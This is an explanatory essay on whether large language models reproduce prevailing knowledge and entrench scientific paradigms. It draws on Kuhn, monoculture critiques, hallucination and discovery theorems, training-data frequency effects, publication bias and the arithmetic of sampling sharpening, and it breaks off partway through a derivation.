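# Do AI systems reproduce prevailing knowledge and entrench dominant paradigms, and what follows for institutional use

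## What does it mean to say that AI reproduces prevailing knowledge?

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Their developers then train them further to make them useful. People wrote most of that text, and most of it records what they thought at the time. Since at least 2021, critics have worried that the models therefore repeat established views, and that heavy use will help those views persist. This worry has grown as scientists have begun to use the models to search the literature, suggest hypotheses and draft papers.

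Critics who say that AI reproduces prevailing knowledge make different complaints. Some object to frozen social values, some to a scientific "monoculture", and some to chatbots that keep steering them back to the conventional view. One of these complaints can be true while another is false, so it helps to know how a model produces an answer and what it would mean for that answer to stay inside a paradigm.

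### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program runs through a large text collection and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 570 gigabytes of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a token (a character, word or string) is, given the text around it. This task doesn't reward truth as such, because the model learns to predict common mistakes in the text just as it learns to predict correct sentences.

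Post-training then changes which answers the model tends to give. In the reward-based version that Robbins (2026) describes in *Thinking Inside the Box*, the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The grader can be a program. When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, the model had to put each mathematics answer in a box where a program could check it, and other programs ran its code against test cases. For work that is harder to check, developers write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Robbins sees conformity in all of this because somebody decides in advance what will count as good. That seems right about rubrics but less convincing about test cases, which fix what a piece of code must do and leave open how it does it.

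When a user asks something, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) explains that generative AI learns the distribution of its training data and generates new samples from it. Post-training then shifts that distribution. So a model holds no single stored answer, and if it is asked the same question many times, more probable answers come up more often. Whether this process can yield knowledge that the training text lacks is a separate formal question.

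### Paradigms, and why Kuhn defended them

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word "paradigm" its present use. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described a paradigm as a past achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes this narrow sense, a model that others imitate, from a wide sense that includes all the theories, methods, instruments and values a field shares. The debate about AI mostly concerns the wide sense.

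Kuhn called work inside a paradigm normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. Like someone doing a crossword, a scientist in normal times expects that a solution exists and that familiar methods will reach it, and does not set out to test the guiding theory. Scientists ignore results that do not fit the theory or explain them away where they can. They lose confidence in the theory only when especially troublesome misfits, or anomalies, accumulate. Kuhn called this loss of confidence a crisis, and he called the replacement of the old framework by a rival a scientific revolution.

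The study of light has changed paradigms more than once. Before Newton, several schools disagreed about what light was. Eighteenth-century physicists learned from Newton's *Opticks* that it consisted of material particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies, which early wave theorists had not done. In the early nineteenth century, Young and Fresnel supplied the basis for a new consensus that light was a wave. Early in the twentieth century, Planck, Einstein and others replaced the wave theory with photons, which have some characteristics of waves and some of particles. Each paradigm gave physicists an accepted account of light and shaped which experiments seemed worth doing.

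Imagine a language model whose training text ends in 1780. If a user asked it what light is, its answer would be "particles" nearly every time. It might occasionally produce the older idea that light is a modification of the medium between the object and the eye, since earlier writers had recorded it. If the user asked for a research proposal, the model might well produce a cleverer way to measure the pressure of light. That proposal could be original and useful and still be normal science. People who worry about AI and paradigms suspect that today's models relate to today's beliefs in the same way. The thought experiment only illustrates this suspicion, because it stipulates what the model would produce, which is the point in dispute.

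Kuhn did not regard the conservatism of normal science as a defect. He granted that it "often suppresses fundamental novelties", but held that it cannot do so for long, because eventually a routine problem defeats the ablest people in the field or a piece of equipment behaves in a way that nobody can explain. His 1959 essay "The Essential Tension" argues, in a central passage reproduced on the website *ART & ORGANISM*, that work within a deep tradition produces more tradition-breaking discoveries than work without shared standards, because no other kind of work is as good at finding the tradition's problems.

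This complicates the complaint about AI, because a system that works faithfully inside a paradigm might bring the paradigm's anomalies to light sooner. Much would depend on whether the system's report shows scientists a result that doesn't fit or explains it away plausibly.

### Four claims that can come apart

"AI reproduces prevailing knowledge" can mean any of the following.

1. Models side with the consensus. Where most qualified people in a field hold a view, the models' answers agree with it.
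2. Their single ideas lack novelty. Any one idea from a model departs little from what is already known.
3. Their ideas taken together lack diversity. The ideas differ little from one another, whether they come from one model or from many.
4. Their use entrenches current views. An established view lasts longer, or spreads further, than it would have without AI.

Agreement with the consensus, novelty, diversity and entrenchment each require different evidence. To check whether an AI system agrees with the consensus, researchers need to know what experts think. They have to compare the system's ideas with the existing literature to judge novelty, and with each other to judge diversity. Entrenchment is a claim about cause and effect, and it is the hardest to establish because researchers have to estimate what a field would have believed if its members had not used AI.

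A language model's answers can be original and still resemble those of other models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object such as a fork or a hammer. The researchers represented words as points in a mathematical space, then measured originality by how far a response lay from its prompt, and diversity by how far each respondent's answers lay from everyone else's. The models matched or beat the people on originality, but their answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers. Instructions to be more creative slightly increased the variety of the models' answers, but the people's answers still varied more.

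So a person who reads one model's answer might fairly call it original, but an editor who reads hundreds of such answers would see the same idea repeatedly. The study is limited as evidence about research because its models date from around 2024 (GPT-4o and Llama 3 among them) and finding a use for a fork is very different from forming a hypothesis. It does have a human comparison group, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) finds missing from the evidence for a better-known 2025 claim that models have converged on a "hivemind".

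The other claims can also be true independently of one another. A model could give textbook answers about chemistry and still use that chemistry to design a compound that nobody has made. AI recommendations could also be uniform without favoring the established view. If every laboratory's AI system recommended the same unorthodox hypothesis, the recommendations would have no diversity, but the established view would be more likely to be overturned.

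### From "value-lock" to scientific monoculture

Early concerns that AI reproduces prevailing knowledge were more about society than science. In 2021, Bender and colleagues' first point was about whose writing goes into the training data. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 from links posted by Reddit users. According to a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a far larger web archive, keeping the documents that most resembled GPT-2's training data. Bender and colleagues therefore argue that a large dataset is not necessarily a diverse one.

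The second point was that social movements change how people describe the world, but a model trained on older text keeps the older descriptions. In the paper's example, as Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings faster and more fully, and also wrote and revised articles about earlier incidents. A model trained before those edits would miss the reframing. Bender and colleagues called this danger "value-lock" and doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up.

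That last doubt is much weaker now that developers release new models several times a year and many products search the web as they answer. The argument about whose writing counts has held up better, but it concerns the views that dominate online text, which often differ from expert consensus. A popular misconception may be far more common on the web than its correction. A model that moves from the popular view to the expert one becomes more accurate, but this may not help an unorthodox researcher at all.

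Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, brought the worry into science. Their argument starts from what scientists hope AI will do for them: digest a literature too large to read, stand in for human research participants, analyse enormous datasets, and judge papers without favouritism. These hopes lead scientists to trust the tools as collaborators. The tools suit some questions better than others, mainly quantitative and predictive ones, and they make that work faster, so it multiplies and crowds out the rest. The authors call the result a monoculture of knowing, after the farmer's practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives. They add a monoculture of knowers, in which the standpoint built into the tools takes the place of a varied community of researchers. (Computer scientists use "monoculture" more narrowly, for many institutions relying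 on the same or similar systems, so that their errors coincide.)

Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists could fail to notice AI narrowing their research. Surrounded by new findings, they could come to believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of exploratory breadth, and warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

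Even a perfectly accurate AI tool with no bias towards conventional ideas could narrow science by making one kind of question easier to study. Messeri and Crockett point to a precedent from social science, where self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour when online studies became popular, because they were easy to run online. This makes the mechanism believable, but they were writing a perspective article in 2023 and could only anticipate how strongly it would operate with AI. They present it as a risk of some uses of AI but not others.

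By 2026 the theme had spread well beyond specialists. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) starts from the premise that creativity and collective intelligence depend on people reasoning in different ways. *More Papers, Fewer Ideas?* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports on an opinion piece in *Nature* by a professor at Nanjing Medical University, who sees two possible futures. One is a renaissance in which researchers easily cross disciplinary borders, and the other is a "distributed monoculture" in which laboratories around the world produce similar studies with the same tools. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses Kuhn's vocabulary to warn of a flood of incremental results and fewer paradigm shifts if AI proves useful mainly for work within existing frameworks. The paper treats whether it will as an open question.

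Others expect the same systems to cause upheaval. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a set of AI agents for research, suggests that language models could themselves be catalysts for a paradigm shift. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that AI is already a significant participant in discovery, and that the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. These views conflict with the pessimists' less than they seem to, because the shift *The Denario project* describes is mostly in how people do science. A field could automate all of its research and still keep all of its theories.

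The cultural version of the worry also has doubters. In *AI and People*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Liu Xia (2026) cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points out that globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures keep appearing. Liu also notes that people have begun to avoid words that sound machine-written. This works against uniformity of style, but a scientist can change every telltale word in a paper without changing its hypothesis. For science, the question remains empirical. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) treats monoculture as a hypothesis and looks for signs of a paradigm shift in about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025.

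### The case for repeating the consensus

All of these critics need to answer the objection that, for most questions, the consensus is the best answer available. Somebody who asks a model for the boiling point of ethanol, or whether antibiotics cure a cold, wants what qualified people believe and is better off for getting it. Wenger and Kenett, who criticise the sameness of creative answers, take this for granted when they write that well-trained models should respond similarly to factual questions.

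The objection applies to more than easy facts. A settled view usually has few correct alternatives and many incorrect ones, so a model that disagreed with experts more often, without a way to tell when they are mistaken, would mostly be wrong when it disagreed. Shared beliefs also save researchers work. Kuhn writes that before Newton, each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and that the net result was "something less than science".

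Agreeing with the consensus is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes one when the consensus is mistaken, when a model presents an unresolved dispute as settled, or when the user wanted help with an unconventional idea and got the conventional one instead. Institutions may also have their own reasons to value dissent. But these cases are hard to recognise from within a conversation.

Robbins, a former dean at two public institutions who writes about reforming higher education, reports that the newest models are the most conservative, responding to Robbins's ideas with remarks such as "you're overstating" and requests for evidence. Robbins has evidence of a sort from years of watching how universities behave, but little of it was ever published. This is one user's experience and cannot show how models behave in general, though it does show why the argument is hard to settle by appeal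 to good practice. A careful reader should ask for evidence when a claim is surprising. But if only published evidence counts, a person who knows something unpublished has no way to support it.

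## Does learning from existing text rule out new knowledge?

The imaginary model whose training text ended in 1780 could not have read about photons, but it is harder to say whether it could have arrived at the idea by itself. Some critics think no language model could, whatever its size, because of the way it learns. If they are right, AI must reproduce prevailing knowledge, and tests of particular systems can only measure how faithfully it does so.

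### The argument from training data

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, set out this argument in detail. They begin with the quantity that pretraining minimises, which is in essence

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(next token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens in the training text and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it adds 0.69 to the sum. If the model gave it one chance in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving existing text a high probability. The argument then runs as follows.

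1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text that already exists.
2. The model therefore learns the statistical patterns of that text, and not the causes of the events it describes.
3. From such patterns the model can only interpolate, which means filling in between its examples.
4. New knowledge lies outside the examples, so the model cannot reach it.

Kimuya and colleagues call the boundary the Novelty Horizon. A task lies beyond it if the answer falls outside the convex hull of the training data, if it requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or if it depends on information that first appeared after the training text was collected. For dots on paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. They also place paradigm shifts beyond the horizon.

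One test of the idea used an electrical circuit with a deliberate short and diodes that limit the voltage. A GPT-5.2-class model wrote scripts to simulate measurements, first given only the nominal voltages and currents, then given the full experimental procedure. At the 2.5-volt setting, the real circuit settled at about 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. The first script gave 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, about sixteen times the real power, and the second gave 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes. The simulated readings also followed Ohm's law almost perfectly, whereas real sensors add noise.

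The study is thin support for such a general claim. It covers one kind of circuit and one class of model, and the researchers infer that the circuit lies outside the convex hull from how specialised it is, without computing the hull. An engineer who knew diodes would probably have guessed the voltage better than the model did. But an engineer who wrote down sensor readings without running the experiment would also be inventing them, which isn't what scientists mean by discovery.

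Kimuya and colleagues also don't claim that language models can never produce anything new. They allow that a model could cross the horizon if it controlled a physical simulator or kept learning from new results, though they add that such a system would no longer be a pure language model. Their argument therefore concerns a model that works alone from its pretraining. They also argue that a simulator helps only where somebody already knows the right equations, and that these are missing at the edge of knowledge.

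### Predicting a text includes predicting its minority views

The first premise describes pretraining accurately, but it does not imply that a model will repeat the prevailing view, because pretraining penalises a model for overstating how common that view is. Suppose nine in ten texts on a question give answer A and one in ten gives answer B. A model that assigns the answers probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent has an average loss of 0.33 on the word that names the answer. If it assigns them 99 and 1 per cent, its average loss rises to 0.47, and if it gives B no probability, its loss becomes infinite the first time B appears.

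Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this pressure tends to make a pretrained model at least roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning. Later training and the way software picks tokens can increase the majority's lead, but that effect does not come from learning to predict text.

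According to this reply, a model trained on existing text learns from minority views as well as the dominant one. This matters for unorthodox work because earlier versions of a field's next paradigm are sometimes already in the literature. The reply only covers ideas that someone has written down, however. The imaginary model could draw on early wave theories of light, but it would have had no such help with photons.

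### New combinations, and the trouble with the convex hull

The claim that models can only interpolate is hard to square with the geometry of high-dimensional data. Interpolating here means staying inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows how little this region covers when data have many dimensions. It cites a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball, the number of examples must exceed about 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions, before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. With 100 dimensions, that is about eleven trillion examples. Kimuya and colleagues say language models use 512 to 8,192 dimensions to represent a token, and even 512 would require more than 10^74 examples.

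Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues examined only 30 of the 512 dimensions in which an image-recognition network represents each picture. In those 30 dimensions, about 1 per cent of the new pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, fell inside the hull of the training pictures. Such networks still recognise new pictures well, so being outside the hull does not predict failure.

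*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes part of this. It finds that most test samples do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and concludes that the networks interpolate. But whether a sample lay inside the hull was again a poor predictor of accuracy, and its closeness to the training examples was a better one.

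Either result damages the argument. If new cases mostly lie outside the hull, models regularly handle cases that should be beyond them if the argument were right. If most lie inside, interpolation can produce new things. For example, eighty chemical elements give 82,160 possible sets of three, even before counting different proportions, and a model that has read about all eighty will have read about only some of those sets. The premise holds only as a matter of degree, in that a model's answers get less reliable as they move away from its examples.

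The condition about dates has a similar weakness, because it treats two kinds of new information as one. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, and a model can't infer it from other text. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, and a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen that pair. A theorem that somebody proves next year may follow entirely from axioms in print today, and AI systems have since solved open problems of this kind. Finding the mass of an undiscovered particle, by contrast, may require a measurement.

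A formal result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan also shows that true examples alone can be enough to generate new true statements. They imagined a list of possible worlds, each with its own infinite set of valid statements. A learner sees valid statements from one of these worlds and must produce others it has not seen. They proved that some procedure eventually succeeds for every such list. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes this result as background to its own work.

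Suppose the valid statements are the multiples of some unknown number. A learner that has seen only 12 can safely answer 24, whatever the unknown number is, because every number that divides 12 also divides 24. So premises 1 and 2 can both hold while the conclusion fails. But the safe answers may include only some of the valid statements. If the unknown number is 2, then 14 is also valid, but a learner that has seen only 12 would be guessing.

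### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

How often a model takes that kind of risk depends on how much its data leave out. Statisticians call the quantity missing mass: the total probability of things that are possible but never appeared in the data. It sounds impossible to measure, but the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, does it with one division:

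estimated missing mass = (number of items seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

Suppose a botanist crosses a meadow and records 20 plants: nine daisies, six clovers, two buttercups, an orchid, a thistle and a poppy. Three species appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next plant belongs to a species not yet on the list is 3/20, or 15 per cent.

We can see why this works by taking each plant off the list in turn and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. A daisy would not, because eight others remain. Only the orchid, the thistle and the poppy would have been new, which is three cases in 20. With so few plants the estimate is rough, but its error shrinks approximately with the square root of the number of observations.

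### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They assumed conditions more favorable than real ones. In their setup, the training text contains no errors, and each document states at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, like the stranger's lunch, and false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones. Once the model has seen its training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

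A calibrated model must then give unseen statements about as much probability as they really have, which is the missing mass. But it has no basis for choosing among them, and nearly all of them are false. So most of that probability goes to falsehoods. For their simplest case, Kalai and Vempala proved that with at least 99 per cent probability

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

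where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when n is large and falsehoods are plentiful, which leaves the share of facts seen once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give birthdays as an example. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

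"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", by Kalai and Vempala, makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Its bound does not imply errors about facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow from rules, and a model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but its answers would never surprise anyone.

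Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, under the same assumptions about facts, a model that "innovates" will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If it spreads its probability widely over unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones because those are so numerous. If it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones. Within this framework, a model can avoid falsehoods entirely only by never going beyond its training data.

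Das and Srivastava also tried the idea on very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected as not being reviews. The researchers leave open whether this relationship holds for modern systems, which are far less crude.

These theorems do not prove that AI cannot discover anything, because they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption excludes discovery from the start, since it rules out any clue that one conjecture is better than another. It is reasonable for facts such as what strangers ate for lunch. In science, however, existing knowledge makes some conjectures far more promising than others, and researchers depend on that when they choose what to test.

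### Discoveries and errors lie outside the same data

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, change that assumption. They divide statements into those in the training data, a "frontier" of promising candidates, and a vast remainder that is almost all false. The training data make each frontier candidate more plausible than a random guess but don't settle whether it is true. A discovery is a true statement that the training data do not contain.

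When a model proposes new claims at the frontier of knowledge, the ratio of falsehoods to discoveries depends on how likely each claim is to be true. If each has an even chance, the model produces on average one falsehood for every discovery, and if each has one chance in ten, it produces nine. A researcher can improve this ratio by staying close to what is known, but the discoveries will be smaller.

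Uzunoglu and colleagues then proved that the share of facts seen once limits discovery as well as error. For a reasonably calibrated model, the probability it gives to discoveries is at most about that share multiplied by the truth rate of the best frontier candidates, so a larger share, which leads to more falsehoods, also leaves more room for discovery. That probability also has a minimum, which falls as more of the model's guesses miss the frontier altogether.

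To test this, they trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose materials. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the database between then and September 2025. The training sets were equal in size, but the share of examples with a combination of elements that appeared only once ranged from none to all. The more of these one-off combinations a model trained on, the more of the later formulas it recovered. The same pattern appeared when the models proposed small edits to DNA sequences.

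Discoveries rose with the share of one-off examples even when every training set of 10,000 examples came from the same 5,000 combinations of elements, which suggests that more varied training sets don't fully explain the effect. In tests of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, falsehoods rose alongside discoveries. After three or five passes over the same examples, calibration worsened and the advantage of one-off examples disappeared.

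These results are direct evidence against the claim that models cannot go beyond their training text, since the models named materials that were absent from their training examples and new to the database. The discoveries were modest, however, because each prompt supplied the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure, leaving the model to work out the proportions. Kuhn would have called this puzzle-solving, since it stays within chemistry's existing framework. Only exact matches with already recorded materials counted as successes, so a valid but different answer counted as a failure.

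If the result carries over to pretraining on the whole literature, which nobody has shown, a model's ability to make discoveries and help with unorthodox ideas would depend on unusual findings that only one laboratory had reported, and only once. A literature in which everyone restates the same facts would give it less material for discovery.

### Search and feedback add what the text lacks

The argument from training data rests on the unstated premise that text is a model's only source of information. That is no longer true of the systems developers build. When a program checked a new answer from DeepSeek's R1-Zero to a mathematics problem, the result was information that no web page contained. Reinforcement learning uses many such results to change the model. A research agent that runs code or controls a simulator also gets new information from the results, as Kimuya and colleagues concede.

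Search can find solutions that a model is unlikely to produce on any single attempt. If a model has one chance in a hundred of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then 500 attempts will include at least one solution more than 99 per cent of the time. The search can still succeed even if the model's single most likely answer is wrong. But when the right answer has one chance in a trillion, finding it would take too many attempts to be practical, so what the model learned from text still limits which discoveries search can make.

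The search is useful only if there is a way to identify the solution. In the materials experiment, sixteen attempts found far more of the hidden formulas than one attempt, but the researchers already knew the formulas and could check the attempts against them. A laboratory with sixteen proposals and no known answer would have to make the materials and measure them.

Das and Srivastava interpret their result as suggesting that hallucination is what innovation becomes when a model has no feedback on which of its new statements are right. With such feedback, developers might reduce the errors and keep the innovation. They did not prove this interpretation, but it fits the way these systems have developed.

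### Telling a discovery from an error

Karbasi and colleagues asked whether a program could detect hallucinations automatically. Their detector receives true statements from an unknown world, one at a time, and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. They proved that this is exactly as hard as working out which world the statements come from, which is impossible for most collections of possible worlds.

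The difficulty is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model produces all of them. The detector has seen nothing above a million. Is the model's "1,000,001" an error, or a truth that has not come up yet? If the detector calls it an error, the next example may prove it wrong, and this can happen again at every higher number. (Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of a hidden number as their example, which appears to be a slip, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually reveals the hidden number.)

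Adding labelled false examples changes the result. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is always possible if the detector receives every possible statement in turn, marked true or false. The detector can wait, because any falsehood the model produces will eventually arrive with the label "false". The wait may be very long, so the theorem shows what kind of information is necessary but little about how much would be enough in practice.

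The original argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Models can go beyond their text, but without a verifier or new observations they cannot reliably tell their discoveries from their errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, so the limit does not come from predicting one word at a time. A scholar who read everything but never tested anything would face much the same difficulty. Logic partly addresses the problem, because a model can check a derivation step by step without new observations.

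Language models do carry some information about their own reliability. SelfCheckGPT, a method that Karbasi and colleagues describe, asks a model the same question repeatedly and treats answers that vary as suspect. This works because a model tends to give the same answer each time when it has learned a fact well. But a true, unconventional hypothesis might come up only once in a hundred attempts, and this test would not distinguish it from a mistake. Such a filter makes a model more accurate about settled matters but could also discard its best new ideas.

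It also matters who writes the labels. Karbasi and colleagues take their theorem as support for training on expert feedback, but the theorem requires only that the labels be correct. A proof checker supplies correct labels whatever mathematicians believe. A panel of physicists in 1780 would have marked "light is a wave" as false, and a detector trained on their labels would have learned to reject it too.

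## Why do models tend to give the established answer?

A model that can go beyond its training text may still do so very rarely, because several steps can make an unorthodox answer less likely. Some claims appear in the training text far more often than others, which can make the model more likely to repeat them. Post-training and the software that picks each token can then widen this difference in probability. If different developers' models go through similar steps, a user who asks a second model may get the same answer.

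### Common claims are easier to learn

A calibrated model reproduces the sides of a disagreement in roughly the proportions found in its training text, but only if it has learned both. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six stages of a model's pretraining and finds that the more often a fact appeared in the text, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly. This pattern appeared early and grew stronger during training.

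This is a correlation, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being simpler or more plainly stated. A clean test would be to pretrain the same model twice, on texts that differ only in how often a fact appears. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes no causal claims because such retraining is expensive.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers took finished models and trained them a little further on 4,000 sentences about pairs of people, with 40 sentences for each person. They varied how unevenly the sentences covered the facts that distinguished the two people, then measured which of the two the model preferred as the answer to a question. In all nine runs, greater exposure to one person's distinguishing facts shifted the model's preference toward that person. So frequency does cause preference, at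 least in a short burst of extra training. The effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

Frequency would matter less if training favoured true claims regardless of how often they appeared. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, it assigned the correct solution 48.8 per cent, effectively showing no preference.

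A mistaken scientific theory is usually more like a false rule than a collection of random errors. The particle and wave theories of light, for example, both made systematic predictions. If Krestnikov's result carries over to scientific writing, pretraining has no built-in tendency to pick the right theory, and the number of texts on each side matters a great deal. That is a big assumption, because most of the models were tiny by current standards and both figures come from mathematics problems. The models also slightly favored the truth over one false rule of a different kind, so they do not always learn a consistent error as readily as the truth.

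### What journals leave out

Journals distort the proportions before training starts, because they publish few null results (findings that a treatment made no difference or that two things are unrelated). If twenty teams test a drug that does nothing, about one will get a positive result by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If that team publishes and only two of the other nineteen do, the literature contains one positive result in three trials. A model could learn this literature perfectly and still put the rate of positive results at 33 per cent, when it was really 5 per cent.

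In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) calls the distortion the null result gap and estimates it at about 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan also estimates that an AI system that retrieves papers, generates hypotheses and then evaluates them automatically could more than double the distortion. These are rough calculations about the literature and an idealised system, not measurements of any actual model.

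*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) treats the inherited bias as a hypothesis and proposes a way to check it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give language models only what was known when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. If the hypothesis is right, the models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed. Publication bias itself is an old and familiar problem, but its passage into AI systems is so far an inference. (It may be one reason why AI systems rarely propose null hypotheses, a pattern that *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports.)

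### Sharpening makes a majority view nearly unanimous

So far, a view that takes up a tenth of the text might still get about a tenth of the answers. Sharpening changes that. It is any step that makes a model's likely answers more likely and its rare answers rarer. A simple form raises every probability to a power γ (gamma) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

sharpened probability of answer i = p_i^γ / Σ_j p_j^γ

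When γ is 1, the probabilities don't change. Suppose a model gives the established view a probability of 90 per cent and a minority view 10 per cent, and γ is 2. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, so the minority view's probability falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2 per cent. With γ = 3, it falls to about 0.14 per cent. A user who asked the question a hundred times would see the minority view about ten times before sharpening and about once after it with γ = 2.

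Rarer answers lose a larger share of their probability. A solution that comes up once in a hundred tries will almost always appear within 500 attempts. But if a single wrong answer makes up the other 99 per cent of answers and γ is 2, the solution's chance per attempt drops to about one in 10,000, and 500 attempts will find it only about 5 per cent of the time.

The most direct way to sharpen a model is to lower its sampling temperature. The software divides the model's score for each candidate token by the temperature before drawing one, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1/temperature. A temperature of 0.5 therefore gives γ = 2, and as the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. With top-p at 0.9, the software would discard the 10 per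 cent view.

Low temperature favors the majority view, as follows from the arithmetic above, which is exact when one token decides between the views, as in a multiple-choice question. In a long answer, the outcome also depends on wording, because the software sharpens the probabilities of individual tokens rather than whole views. If people express the majority view in many different ways, its probability is spread over many sentences that are each rare, and it can gain less from sharpening than a view with one stock phrase.

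### How a taste for familiar text produces the same exponent

Training on human ratings can make a model favor its most likely answers more strongly, even when the temperature stays at 1. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar, easily processed text, which leads raters to score such text higher than its quality deserves. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process.

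The derivation takes four steps. Let p(y) be the probability the original model assigns to an answer y, and q(y) the answer's real quality.

1. Raters reward quality and also familiarity. Since the original model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text, its own probabilities can stand in for how familiar an answer is. The reward is then r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y), where α (alpha) is the strength of the bias.

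2. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward without straying too far from the original model. It maximises

 Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / p(y))

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model departs from the original. β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

3. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y)) must come to the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

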